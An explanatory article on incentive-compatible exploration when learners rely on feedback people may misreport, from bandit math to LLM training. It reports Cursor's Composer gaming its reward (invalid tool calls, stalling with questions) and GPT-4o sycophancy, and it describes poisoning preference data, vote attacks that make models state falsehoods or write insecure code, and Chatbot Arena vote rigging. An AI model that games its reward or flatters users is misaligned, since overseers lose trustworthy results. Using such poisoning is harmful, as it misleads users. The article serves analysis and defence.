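# Incentive-compatible exploration when an AI system learns from feedback that people may misreport

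## The problem: learning by trial from feedback that may be false

Incentive-compatible exploration is a problem in both machine learning and economics. It arises when a system learns by trial and error and the trials involve people with interests of their own. A restaurant site has to send some diners to a place nobody has reviewed before it can tell whether the food is good. A company that trains a chatbot has to show people answers of uncertain quality and ask which they prefer. Both depend on people to go along with the trial and to report how it went. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the mathematics back to 1933 and names medical trials as the original application, where the aim was to find out which treatment works while harming as few patients as possible.

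### The feedback loop

The learner, which is either the AI system or the platform training it, chooses actions and updates on feedback. A reporter is anyone whose feedback the learner uses, whether a user, a paid rater, a developer or another AI agent. The learner and reporters interact in a loop of five steps.

1. The learner acts. It recommends a restaurant, shows an advertisement or answers a question.
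2. A reporter observes the result, which the learner often cannot see: whether the meal was good, whether the answer was right.
3. The reporter sends feedback, such as a star rating or a choice between two answers.
4. The learner updates its estimate of how good that action is.
5. The learner's later behaviour affects the reporter, who gets better or worse recommendations, more or less pay, more or fewer customers.

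The fifth step creates a motive to misreport, because a reporter who cares what the learner does next, or what it pays, may do better by reporting falsely. A misreport is feedback that differs from what the reporter observed or prefers, given to influence the learner or to collect a payment. Honest mistakes and unusual preferences are not misreports.

Because of steps one and four, false answers do more damage here than in an ordinary survey, where a few of them make the average slightly wrong. A few false answers about an action may lead the learner to stop taking it, and then no further evidence about that action comes in.

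### Bandit problems, exploration and regret

The standard model of learning by trial is the bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several that look identical but pay out at different rates. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of K options, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. Each arm has a fixed average reward, which the learner does not know at the start. On a news site, the arms might be headlines and the reward a click.

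The learner sees only the reward of the option it chooses, so it has to explore. Exploring means choosing an option to learn about it even though another currently looks better. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) gives an example of what happens when nobody explores. Two options have fixed but unknown rewards, and option 1 looks better in advance. The first person tries option 1 and tells everyone the reward. If it is higher than what people expect from option 2, everyone after that also chooses option 1, and option 2 is never tried, even if it is far better.

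Regret measures what the learner loses by not knowing the best arm from the start. Write μ(a) for the average reward of arm a, m for the highest of these averages, and aₜ for the arm chosen in round t. Then

R(T) = T·m − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

The first term is the expected reward from playing the best arm every round, and the bracket is the expected reward of the arms the learner played. If regret is sublinear, the learner's average expected reward per round approaches that of the best arm as T grows. A learner that settles on the wrong arm has linear regret because it falls short of the best arm by the same expected amount each round.

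An upper-confidence-bound rule is one of the best-known ways to keep regret low. For each arm, the learner takes the average reward and adds a margin for uncertainty that shrinks each time it tries the arm. It then picks the arm with the highest total. An arm's total can be high because its average reward is high or because the learner has rarely tried it, and Slivkins points out that either is a good reason to choose it. In his version the margin is √(2 log T / n), where n is the number of times the learner has tried the arm.

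To prove that this works, suppose every arm's average lies within its margin of the true mean, which happens with probability at least 1 − 2/T². The learner chose the arm with the highest total, so that total is at least the best arm's total, which is at least m. The chosen arm's total can exceed its true mean by at most two of its own margins, so its true mean falls short of the best by no more than that amount. Since margins shrink with use, an arm that the learner has tried many times cannot be much worse than the best. Summing these shortfalls over all rounds gives expected regret of order √(K·T·log T), and no algorithm can guarantee better than order √(K·T) across all problems.

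All of this rests on the averages being averages of real rewards.

### Three false ratings

Suppose two options, A and B, satisfy 60 and 50 per cent of the people who try them. Users press thumbs-up, which counts as 1, or thumbs-down, which counts as 0. A greedy learner tries each option ten times and from then on picks whichever has the higher average. If users report honestly and the results match the true rates exactly, A gets six thumbs-up and B gets five, so the learner settles on A.

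Now suppose three of A's six satisfied users press thumbs-down. A's average drops to 0.3, and the learner switches to B. Since the learner no longer tries A, that average stays at 0.3, and the learner will return to A only if B's average falls below it. B starts with five thumbs-up out of ten and has a true rate of 0.5, so the chance that this ever happens is about 2 per cent. If it doesn't happen, then after 1,000 rounds the learner has used B 990 times, with a regret of 0.1 each time and 99 in total. If it had stayed with A, the total would have been 1. Two false ratings would have done less harm, because A's average would have been 0.4 and the learner would have had roughly a one in three chance of returning to it.

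Greedy learners are fragile even when everyone is honest, and misreports make this weakness worse. With ten truthful ratings for each option, B finishes ahead of A by luck about a quarter of the time. Slivkins sets as an exercise the more general result that, under certain conditions, a greedy learner permanently abandons the better of two options with a probability at least proportional to the gap between them. A and B meet those conditions when the learner starts with fewer than 100 tries of each.

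An upper-confidence-bound learner in the same position does better because exploring lets it recover from a small lie. With T = 1,000 and ten tries each, both margins are about 1.18, so A's total is 1.48 and B's is 1.68. The learner picks B, but five more tries shrink B's margin to 0.96. If B's average is still 0.5, its total is now 1.46 and the learner goes back to A. About twenty honest ratings later, A's average should have caught up with B's.

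The learner does not correct for steady misreporting. If a third of A's satisfied users always press thumbs-down, A's apparent rate falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the learner will efficiently conclude that B is better. The regret bound still holds for the rewards people report, but it guarantees nothing about the rewards they actually receive.

### Rules that make honesty pay

In economics, a mechanism is a rule, fixed in advance, that turns what participants report into a decision and perhaps into payments. For example, a sealed-bid auction turns bids into a winner and a price. Participants might try to game such a rule through what they report.

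A mechanism is incentive-compatible if no participant expects to gain by departing from the intended behaviour. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of rain, and his pay is 1 minus the squared error of his forecast. He expects to earn 0.79 if he reports 70 per cent and only 0.70 if he reports 100 per cent, so he has no incentive to misreport what he believes.

"Strategyproof" is a stronger term, meaning that truthful reporting is best for each reporter whatever the others report. For example, in a majority vote between two candidates, voting for the one you like less can never help you, however everyone else votes.

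A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, because a lone driver who switches to the left will crash. Everyone driving on the left is also an equilibrium, and the possibility of more than one matters for reporting schemes. If a platform pays two raters whenever their answers match, honest answers may well be an equilibrium, but so is an agreement to answer "good" every time without looking.

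Papers use different standards for incentive compatibility. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) counts a mechanism as incentive-compatible when truthful reporting is a strict equilibrium, meaning that each reporter does strictly worse by lying if the others are honest. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists a more demanding goal, that truth-telling should maximise a reporter's expected payment whatever strategies the others use. A scheme can meet the equilibrium standard and still fail if enough reporters agree to lie.

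### Two promises with one name

The definition of "incentive-compatible" doesn't specify which behaviour the rule requires. In work on exploration, it can be compliance, where people follow a recommendation to try something, or truthful reporting, where they say honestly how it went after trying it. Most confusion in the subject comes from assuming that a rule that guarantees compliance also guarantees truthful reporting.

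The literature on recommendation policies, which persuade users to explore by controlling what they know, is about whether users will follow the recommendations. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) calls an algorithm Bayesian incentive-compatible when the recommended action maximises each user's expected reward, given what that user believes. The paper does not consider whether users report truthfully afterwards, because in its model the planner observes everything that happens in a round. In Slivkins's setup too, the user acts, a reward follows, and the principal (the website) observes both. The motivating examples are sites such as Yelp, which learn about a meal from what diners choose to write. Assuming that the platform observes the reward is reasonable for a click or a journey time that it logs itself, but not for a review, which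 the user may misreport.

"Incentive-compatible" can also refer to honesty. *Exploration and Incentivizing Participation in Randomized Trials* (2022) defines a Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism as one in which each participant does best by truthfully reporting his type, which is what he privately knows about himself, provided that earlier participants did so. This is different from truthfully reporting how a treatment turned out.

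Some economists distinguish between obedience, which means following a recommendation, and truthfulness, which means reporting honestly. In *Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination* (2023), players report first and then receive a recommendation, so obedience applies to the second stage. In *Coordinating Treatment Allocation and Recommendation* (2026), the two conditions apply to different people. The receivers of a recommendation must find the average quality of the recommended agents high enough to act on, and the agents must have no reason to misstate their type to get treatment or a recommendation.

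Checking obedience and truthfulness separately may not be enough, because a person could lie to get a more useful recommendation and then not follow it. Neither check covers this combination, called a double deviation. *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (2022) uses "incentive compatibility" for the full requirement, which also rules out double deviations, and proves that the separate checks are sufficient when payoffs are linear.

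People can follow a recommendation and then misreport the result. For example, a diner takes a site's advice to try a new restaurant because it is his best option given what he knows. The food is excellent, but he gives it one star so that it will be easier to get a table next week. He followed the advice, as the policy's theorem guarantees, but the site has learned something false from his rating.

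### What reporters want

Reporters can have motives other than the diner's, and a remedy that works against one motive can be useless against another. Some reporters want more influence or more pay. A rater whose future weight or fee depends on a score will report whatever raises the score, true or not. Other reporters are arms, or own one, and want the learner to choose that arm more often. They include advertisers, sellers, and developers whose tools compete for use. Slivkins describes a model of this kind in which agents collect rewards that the algorithm cannot see and decide how much to pass on.

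A reporter may instead want to change what the model says. In the attack on language models discussed next, someone upvotes a chatbot's false answer so that other people will see more like it, and needs no payment to do so.

People may also misreport to save effort, and this motive is probably common. *An Information Theoretic Framework* points out that once a platform pays for answers, some people will answer large numbers of questions for the money without trying to get them right. *Peer Truth Serum* notes that if honest reporting is strictly better than the alternatives, the platform can fix this by scaling up the payments until the gain from honesty covers the effort.

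Finally, some reporters want to do harm. A competitor who posts many false ratings on a site benefits from the damage, and no reasonable payment will persuade him to stop.

### Four questions for each case

The first question to ask of any scheme is therefore what the reporter wants, and the second is what the learner can observe for itself. If the learner has verification, meaning it can later observe the true outcome independently of the report, paying people to be honest is fairly easy. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) describes the standard solution, a proper scoring rule. This is a payment formula, like the rain forecaster's, under which people expect to earn the most by stating their real beliefs.

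Often nobody can check whether a report is true, as when a diner says he enjoyed his meal. For such cases, Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2015), in *A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations*, propose paying a reporter only when a peer gives the same answer, and paying less for answers on which people often agree anyway. A rater who labels every picture "harmless" because most of them are would earn little for each match. They show that, with many tasks, honest reporting earns close to the most that reporters can get in any equilibrium where they all behave alike. This gives reporters a reason to be honest, but other equilibria remain possible.

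Learners also differ in how they can influence reporters' incentives. A learner may be able to pay reporters, give some reports more weight than others, select a reporter's product more or less often, or exclude a reporter altogether. A chatbot company that collects free ratings from anonymous users has no payments to adjust, and excluding a user has little effect if that user can open another account.

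Finally, the system needs protection against people who misreport despite the incentives. An incentive guarantee assumes that people understand the rule, correctly judge their own interests, and want the reward it offers. Some will misunderstand the rule, some will collude, and saboteurs want something other than the reward. For these cases, the useful guarantee is a limit on the damage that depends on how much false feedback the system receives, regardless of motive.

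## One user changing a language model through ratings

### How ratings reach training

ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers, and OpenAI, which runs it, has trained on these ratings. The fullest account of this training concerns a faulty update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and started withdrawing it three days later.

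OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training a model first on a broad set of good answers, then giving it prompts, scoring its responses with several reward signals, and adjusting it to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users, among other things, and their relative weights shape the finished model. The April update to GPT‑4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings probably made the flattery worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI post about the same update, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

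Users who press thumbs-up on flattery are reporting what they like, so their ratings are not misreports. Still, ratings probably helped change the model for everyone, and the checks before release did not prevent it. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the usual name for this kind of flattery, and released the update.

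Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on what users do as well as on what they say. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the user accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

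0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step. Jain calls this unusual, since most other developers train on fixed datasets or paid raters and release a new model every few months. The model that came out of it made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate.

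The same arithmetic shows how misreports could make the model withhold a suggestion. If users honestly accept a kind of suggestion 30 per cent of the time, its expected reward is 0.05 and the model keeps showing it. If they falsely reject one in five of the suggestions they would have accepted, p drops to 0.24, the expected reward becomes −0.01, and the model learns to withhold the suggestion. It then gets no more feedback on that suggestion, just as the greedy learner got no more feedback on option A.

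By March 2026 Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours, after testing it for significant regressions. In one comparison, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

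Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so on tasks it was likely to fail, the model learned to make invalid calls to avoid the penalty for failing. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor fixed both problems. Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get something done won't tolerate it. But a user who wants to change the model has no reason to complain when it does what he was training it to do, and neither of Cursor's accounts discusses such users. Keeping an edit is harder to fake than a thumbs-up, since the user then has to work with that code, but he could avoid this by using a throwaway project.

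### Attackers who could write the training data

In early work on false ratings, the attacker had more power than a user has. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied developers who train on public collections of preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, with a label for the better one. The attacker adds pairs whose answers and labels he has written himself, so that the trained model will mention a chosen company or group favourably or unfavourably. The paper gives the example of a marketing team that wants the model to praise its products and criticise a competitor's.

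They tested this on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer using RLHF first trains a reward model on the labelled pairs to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The team added 2,000 false pairs to one dataset of 44,000. Before the attack, the reward model scored the attacker's answers higher than the ones people had originally chosen 22 per cent of the time, averaged over the targets. Afterwards, it did so 88 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72 per cent, so a developer checking only that figure would not have noticed the attack.

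In the second stage, the language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the team trained it on the one the reward model scored highest. In most of the experiments, one round of this doubled how often the model wrote what the attacker wanted. Baumgärtner and colleagues found the false pairs hard to detect because they closely resembled real ones. Using separate data for the reward model and the language model reduced the damage.

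### Votes on the model's own answers

An ordinary user can choose a prompt and vote on the answer the model writes, but he cannot add answers directly to the training data. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025, revised 2026), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues asked whether a user could make a model state falsehoods to other people through prompts and votes alone.

Their experiments use preference tuning, which means training a language model on ratings or comparisons of its answers. The main method was KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer. For a prompt x and an answer y, let

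r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π₀ is the probability that the original model gives this answer and π is the probability that the model in training gives it. So r is positive if the answer has become more likely. With f = 1 for a thumbs-up and f = −1 for a thumbs-down, each vote contributes a loss of

1 − σ(f·β·[r(x, y) − z]).

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, β is a constant that the team set to 0.1, and z measures how far the whole model has moved from the original. Training lowers the loss, so it makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely. The loss does not depend on whether the answer is true or on who voted.

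The attack works because language models answer partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Votes can reinforce only answers the model sometimes gives. Upvotes cannot make the false answer more likely if the model never gives it, because there is nothing to upvote, or if the model already always gives it. In the simplest case, with two possible answers and the kind of training that Jain describes for Tab, upvoting an answer of probability p pushes the model towards it in proportion to p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1. The attacker therefore looks for prompts to which the false answer is one of several the model might give, and relies on the preference carrying over when other people ask a plain question.

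Hillel and colleagues first checked that a user could get such answers. With their prompts, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the false answer 47 per cent of the time and Zephyr-7B 68 per cent. Both are open models with about seven billion parameters. GPT-5, a much stronger OpenAI model, gave the false answer 43 per cent of the time. The team did not train GPT-5, so that figure does not show whether votes would have changed the model.

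### What an insider could do

Before testing what an ordinary user could do, the team measured the largest effect preference tuning could have. They made 10 per cent of 2,000 training examples false by inserting false answers directly into the data with positive ratings. Only someone with access to the training data could do this.

After tuning, the model chose the false statement in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93 per cent of open answers. This is good evidence that preference tuning can change what a model states as fact, although many researchers had described it as a shallow change that affects tone and style. The model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent, which shows that a general test can miss the change.

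### What an ordinary user achieved

For the ordinary user, the team kept the dataset size and the share of false feedback the same, at 200 examples among 1,800 from a public preference dataset. The false votes now had to be on answers that the model could have given to the attacker's prompts. The main results are for Zephyr-7B, with Qwen 2.5-7B as a cross-check.

| What the attacker promoted | Training method | False or insecure choices, multiple choice | False or insecure open answers |
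|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | KTO | 51–65% | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | KTO | 81% | No lasting effect |
| Insecure code | KTO | 53% | 60% |
| An invented animal | DPO | 11% | 5% |

Each multiple-choice question offered one true and one false statement, so guessing would select the false one 50 per cent of the time. Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about the animal only 5 per cent of the time. Afterwards it did so 51 per cent of the time, about as often as it chose the true one. With a more effective kind of prompt, the figure was 65 per cent, so the model tended to choose the false statement. The baseline was higher for the news question, where the model picked the false headline 34 per cent of the time before the attack.

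The attack mostly failed on open questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. When asked about the animal or the news without a list of options, the model answered as it would have before the attack, even after training on 5,000 examples, 40 per cent of them false. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them false, 16 per cent of its open answers were false, but one user would struggle to supply half of a developer's feedback.

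The code result is more worrying. The attacker promoted programs that skip the check on a website's security certificate, which leaves the user's data open to interception. The tuned model did this in 60 per cent of its open answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to reinforce a behaviour the model is already capable of than to give it a new belief. That fits the way votes work, because programmers often take this shortcut and the model might already write it. A developer can at least scan code for this flaw without relying on ratings.

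The last row of the table comes from DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which learns from pairs of answers instead of single votes. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, its loss is

−log σ(β·[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]),

so training widens the gap between them. The authors call the effect comparable to KTO's, but their own figures don't support that. They give the multiple-choice result as 11 per cent "relative to model prior to any fine tuning", which could mean the rate of false choices or the increase in it. On either reading it is far below the result for KTO. Their evidence shows that DPO is not immune, and also that the choice of training method may matter a great deal.

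### Would a large crowd drown out the liar?

The study suggests that one user's votes may affect a model even when many other people vote. In the financial-news experiments, the number of false examples mattered more than their share of the total. The effect became statistically significant with 100 false examples. When ordinary examples outnumbered the false ones by 100 to 1, the model still chose the false headline 73 per cent of the time in multiple-choice questions.

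The paper's tentative explanation is that the false votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback is about other subjects and does little to push it back. If so, a large user base protects popular subjects better than obscure ones. Thousands of honest ratings of recipes and essays would not correct a false claim about an animal that nobody else has asked about.

Conditions in these experiments were very different from those of a deployed chatbot. The largest dataset had around 10,000 examples, whereas Tab handles 400 million requests each day, and nobody has shown that a few hundred votes would still be enough at that scale. The team assembled the false votes with a script instead of collecting them from a live service. They tested only two invented animals, a handful of news stories and one security flaw, and they tuned small models on votes alone, whereas OpenAI combines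 ratings with other reward signals. The experiments also included no defences against false ratings, although researchers have designed training losses that limit their effect, filters that remove them, and ways of combining ratings so that nobody gains by lying.

How well the large developers filter feedback is also unknown. OpenAI's longer write-up and Cursor's two describe no limit on how much one user account can influence training. Hillel and colleagues say that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test, and that they contacted major providers about the attack. Their results make it plausible that one determined user could change a deployed model, particularly in an area like code, but do not show that anyone has done so.

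### Developers who vote for their own models

A developer can have a stronger motive to misreport than a mischievous user. On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and then the site reveals the names. The site combines the votes into a public ranking, and a high place is valuable publicity. A developer who votes for his own model is like a seller who owns one of the arms, and the site has to learn which model is best from votes that include his.

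The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a rating r and assumes that model a beats model b with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

The site chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes together. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that keeping the models anonymous was weak protection against voters favouring one of them. A simple program that counts words could tell whether a chosen model had written an answer, with over 95 per cent accuracy for most of the models they tested.

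They then simulated the ranking from past votes and added false ones. Moving an experimental version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from second place to first took 696 votes, and moving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first took 3,127. Attacking a competitor was no harder, since 557 votes pushed the top model down to second. Because the chosen model appears in only a small share of pairings, the attacker would have to ask about 65 questions for every vote he could use, or about 45,000 questions to move Gemini to first.

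Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way for an attacker to use every pairing to raise his model's rating. The site fits all the ratings together, so a vote between two other models can still change the rating of his. If his model has often beaten B, a vote for B over some third model raises B's rating and tends to raise his model's too. The team simulated this on about 1.7 million past votes, at first assuming that the attacker knew which models he was judging. For six models with an average rank of about 92nd, 5,000 false votes raised the rank by an average of five places. When the attacker voted only for his own model, he gained at most one place from the same number of pairings.

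Min and colleagues count every pairing as a vote, so their 5,000 votes should be compared with the other paper's 45,000 questions for Gemini, not the 696 votes. They say in their abstract that hundreds of votes can improve a ranking. That may be enough to gain a single place, but larger gains took thousands. Models near the top of the table were also harder to move. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose only from fifth to fourth, and GPT-4o mini stayed fourth under every strategy.

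Min and colleagues tested three defences:

- **Suspending users who repeat the same vote.** This removed 80 per cent of the gain from one simple strategy, in which the attacker abstains whenever his own model is absent. Varying the votes defeats it.
- **Comparing each user's votes with normal voting.** This caught some strategies, but when the attacker made about a fifth of his votes normal ones, the detection rate fell to 20 per cent and he kept most of his gain.
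- **Discarding votes that contradict past results.** At its strictest, this reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven. It would also discard honest votes whenever a low-ranked model gave the better answer.

Both teams warned the platform before publishing, with the warnings coming in August and September 2024. Chatbot Arena's developers worked with Huang and colleagues on the response and stated in their paper that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. The site already limited how fast people could vote, screened for bots and malicious users, and discarded votes where an answer revealed the model's name. It was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. Huang and colleagues conclude that these measures substantially raise the cost of an attack. They would do less against a developer who asks staff to vote, because the staff are real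 people and the site has no independent measure of which answer was better.

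## Recommendations that persuade users to explore

Chatbot Arena decides which two models a visitor sees, so it can gather votes on any model. A restaurant site can only recommend an untried restaurant, and each diner goes wherever he expects the best meal. He can benefit from other people's experiments but has no reason to experiment himself, because he will be gone before anyone uses the result. For the same reason, the site cannot threaten him with a later penalty for refusing to explore.

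Research on incentivized exploration studies how to get such short-lived users to try uncertain options without paying them. Ilan Kremer, Yishay Mansour and Motty Perry started this research, mainly with a model of two options whose rewards are the same for every user. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* extended the idea to random rewards and more options. The system hides a few exploratory recommendations among many that are the user's best choice. A user who receives a surprising recommendation cannot tell whether it is exploratory, but knows that exploratory ones are less common.

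### A worked example

Suppose option 1 is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 0.8 to everyone, and option 2 is worth 0.4 on average. The first user tries option 1, which is worth 0.5 on average, and reports what he got. If he reports 0.2, the platform sends every later user to option 2. If he reports 0.8, it sends each later user to option 2 with probability p, to learn about it, and otherwise to option 1. Later users know this policy but see only their own recommendation.

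Consider a user who hears that he should take option 2. If option 1 is worth 0.2, he gains 0.2 by following the advice. If option 1 is worth 0.8, the platform gives this advice only with probability p, and following it costs him 0.4. The advice is worth following if

½ × 0.2 − ½ × p × 0.4 = 0.1 − 0.2p ≥ 0,

so p can be at most ½. At that rate, hearing "option 2" makes the user two-thirds sure that option 1 is the poor kind. This brings his estimate of option 1 down to 0.4, level with option 2. A user who hears "option 1" knows that it is worth 0.8 and goes.

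The policy works only because the first report stays secret. If the platform published a report of 0.8, nobody would try option 2, as in Slivkins's example.

The general condition is the Bayesian incentive constraint. For every user t and every pair of options i and j,

E[μ(i) | the platform recommends i to user t] ≥ E[μ(j) | the platform recommends i to user t],

where μ(i) is the average reward of option i. The user works out these expectations from his prior, meaning his beliefs before he hears the recommendation, and assumes that everyone before him followed their advice. In the basic model all users have the same prior and the platform knows it.

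### The algorithm and its regret

With two options, the algorithm first sends a group of users to option 1. It uses their rewards to work out which option now has the higher expected value, and that option becomes the favourite. It then divides the following users into phases of L people. In each phase, it sends one randomly chosen person to option 2 and everyone else to the favourite. After k phases, the platform has at least k results for option 2.

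Write X for the expected advantage of option 2 over option 1, given the first group's rewards. A recommendation of option 2 is worth following if

E[X | X > 0]·P(X > 0) + (1/L)·E[X | X ≤ 0]·P(X ≤ 0) ≥ 0.

The first term is the user's gain when option 2 is the favourite. The second is his loss when option 2 isn't the favourite and he is the one explorer among the L people in a phase, so it shrinks as phases get longer. In the worked example, X is 0.2 or −0.4 with equal probability, so the condition is 0.1 − 0.2/L ≥ 0. A phase therefore needs at least two people, which is the same limit as p ≤ ½.

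After collecting a few results for each option, the platform still wants low regret over the long run. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* solves this with a black-box reduction, a procedure that turns any bandit algorithm into one whose advice users will follow. Once the platform has enough results for every option, it again divides users into phases of L users. In each phase, it recommends the bandit algorithm's choice to one random user and feeds only that user's reward back to the algorithm. It recommends to everyone else the option that looks best on all the evidence from earlier phases.

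Those other users do at least as well on average as the one who follows the bandit algorithm, because their option is the best available guess. The total regret over t rounds is therefore at most

L·R(t/L) + c·D,

where R is the original algorithm's regret averaged over the prior, c is the number of users in the opening stage, and D is the expected difference between the best option and the worst. If R(t) grows like √t, the first term grows like √(L·t). Phases of 100 people would multiply the regret by ten and add a fixed cost, but the average loss per user would still go to zero.

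### What users believe beforehand

A phase must be longer when the untested option looks worse. If option 2 in the worked example is worth 0.25 on average instead of 0.4, a phase needs 11 people, and at 0.21 it needs 59. Below 0.2 the method fails, because even the lowest possible value of option 1 is higher than what users expect from option 2. More generally, with two options, if no results from option 1 could ever make option 2 look like the better choice, then no algorithm that gives users a strict reason to follow its advice can get anyone to try option 2.

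A platform rarely knows exactly what its users believe. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* also gives an algorithm that needs only the order in which users rank the options beforehand, a rough figure for the lowest expected reward, and an upper bound on one other number that depends on the prior. Users may have different priors if they agree on the ranking. With K options and a gap of Δ between the best and second-best, its regret is at most of order

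C + min(K·log T / Δ, √(K·T·log T)).

The second part matches the regret that good bandit algorithms achieve when users follow recommendations. Kremer, Mansour and Perry had obtained regret of order T^(2/3) for random rewards, because their algorithm fixed its exploration schedule in advance. For a million users, ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound is 10,000 and the newer one is 1,000.

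C measures the loss from having to persuade users. It does not grow with T but can be arbitrarily large for some priors. In some examples it grows exponentially with the number of options, because a user has to prefer the recommended option to every option that looked better beforehand. The paper conjectures that this loss is unavoidable.

Users must also trust the platform to follow its announced policy, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and be indifferent to risk. The paper suggests medical trials as an application, since patients might agree to an uncertain treatment on these terms, but calls this use "highly idealized". A patient who dislikes risk, or who doubts that the doctors are following the stated policy, could reasonably refuse.

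### Users who do not know their place in the queue

*Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) removes the need to know anything specific about users' priors. Users can disagree about which option looks best, and rewards can change over time. The paper instead assumes that each user is unsure how many people the platform served before them.

The argument uses swap regret, which is stricter than ordinary regret. For each option, we look at the rounds in which the platform recommended it and calculate how much more the best single alternative would have earned in those rounds. Swap regret is the sum of these amounts across all options.

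Suppose the swap regret is zero and a user thinks he is equally likely to be any of the T arrivals. When the platform recommends i to him, he expects i to yield its average reward over the rounds in which the platform recommends it. Zero swap regret means that no other option has a higher average over those rounds, so he should follow the advice whatever he believes about the rewards. Someone who knew he was user number 500 could not reason this way, because the platform might be exploring in that round.

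Real algorithms have some swap regret, so the guarantee is approximate. If everyone else follows the advice, no user expects to gain more than a small amount ε by ignoring it. When rewards change slowly, ordinary regret is close enough to swap regret for the argument to work, so the platform can use existing algorithms. Ramalingam and colleagues use Exp4.S, which limits regret over every run of consecutive rounds. They prove that ε goes to zero if each user's uncertainty about his position covers a window that grows faster than about √T. As a rough illustration, they contrast a user who knows he is customer 113,495 with one who knows his position only to within about 500 places either way.

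The two remaining conditions are that a user believes rewards change slowly, and that he believes each option has at least probability α of being the best by a margin Δ. The second condition ensures that he expects the platform to recommend every option reasonably often. This matters because a platform can have low regret even if the advice it almost never gives is bad.

The guarantee becomes useful only with a great many users. With a million users, two options with unchanging rewards between 0 and 1, α = 0.25, Δ = 0.2, and the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1, a user who has no idea of his position could gain at most about 0.04 by ignoring the advice. If he can place himself within a window of 100,000, the limit rises to 0.38. For a window of 1,000, or 500 places either way, the formula guarantees nothing. These are upper limits, so the actual gain from ignoring the advice may be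 smaller.

### The people who do the exploring

In the worked example, once the platform has a report of 0.8, it knows that it is sending its explorers to an option worth half as much on average. Following the advice makes sense for those users only because they haven't seen the report. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) argues that users could see this as a betrayal of trust, since some of them would have done better without the platform.

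A stricter proposed rule compares each recommendation with the user's default option, the one he would choose on his own. The platform picks its recommendation at random, with probabilities set so that the expected reward is at least that of the default, given everything the platform has learned. Suppose the default turns out to be worth 8, and two untested options have expected rewards of 10 and 5. The platform may not send a user to the option with expected reward 5 for certain, but it may do so with probability 0.4 if it otherwise sends him to the one with expected reward 10, because 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.

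This protection reduces what the platform can learn. If the default had been worth 11, the rule would have permanently excluded both untested options. In the worked example, the rule sets p to zero, so the platform never learns what option 2 is worth when option 1 is good.

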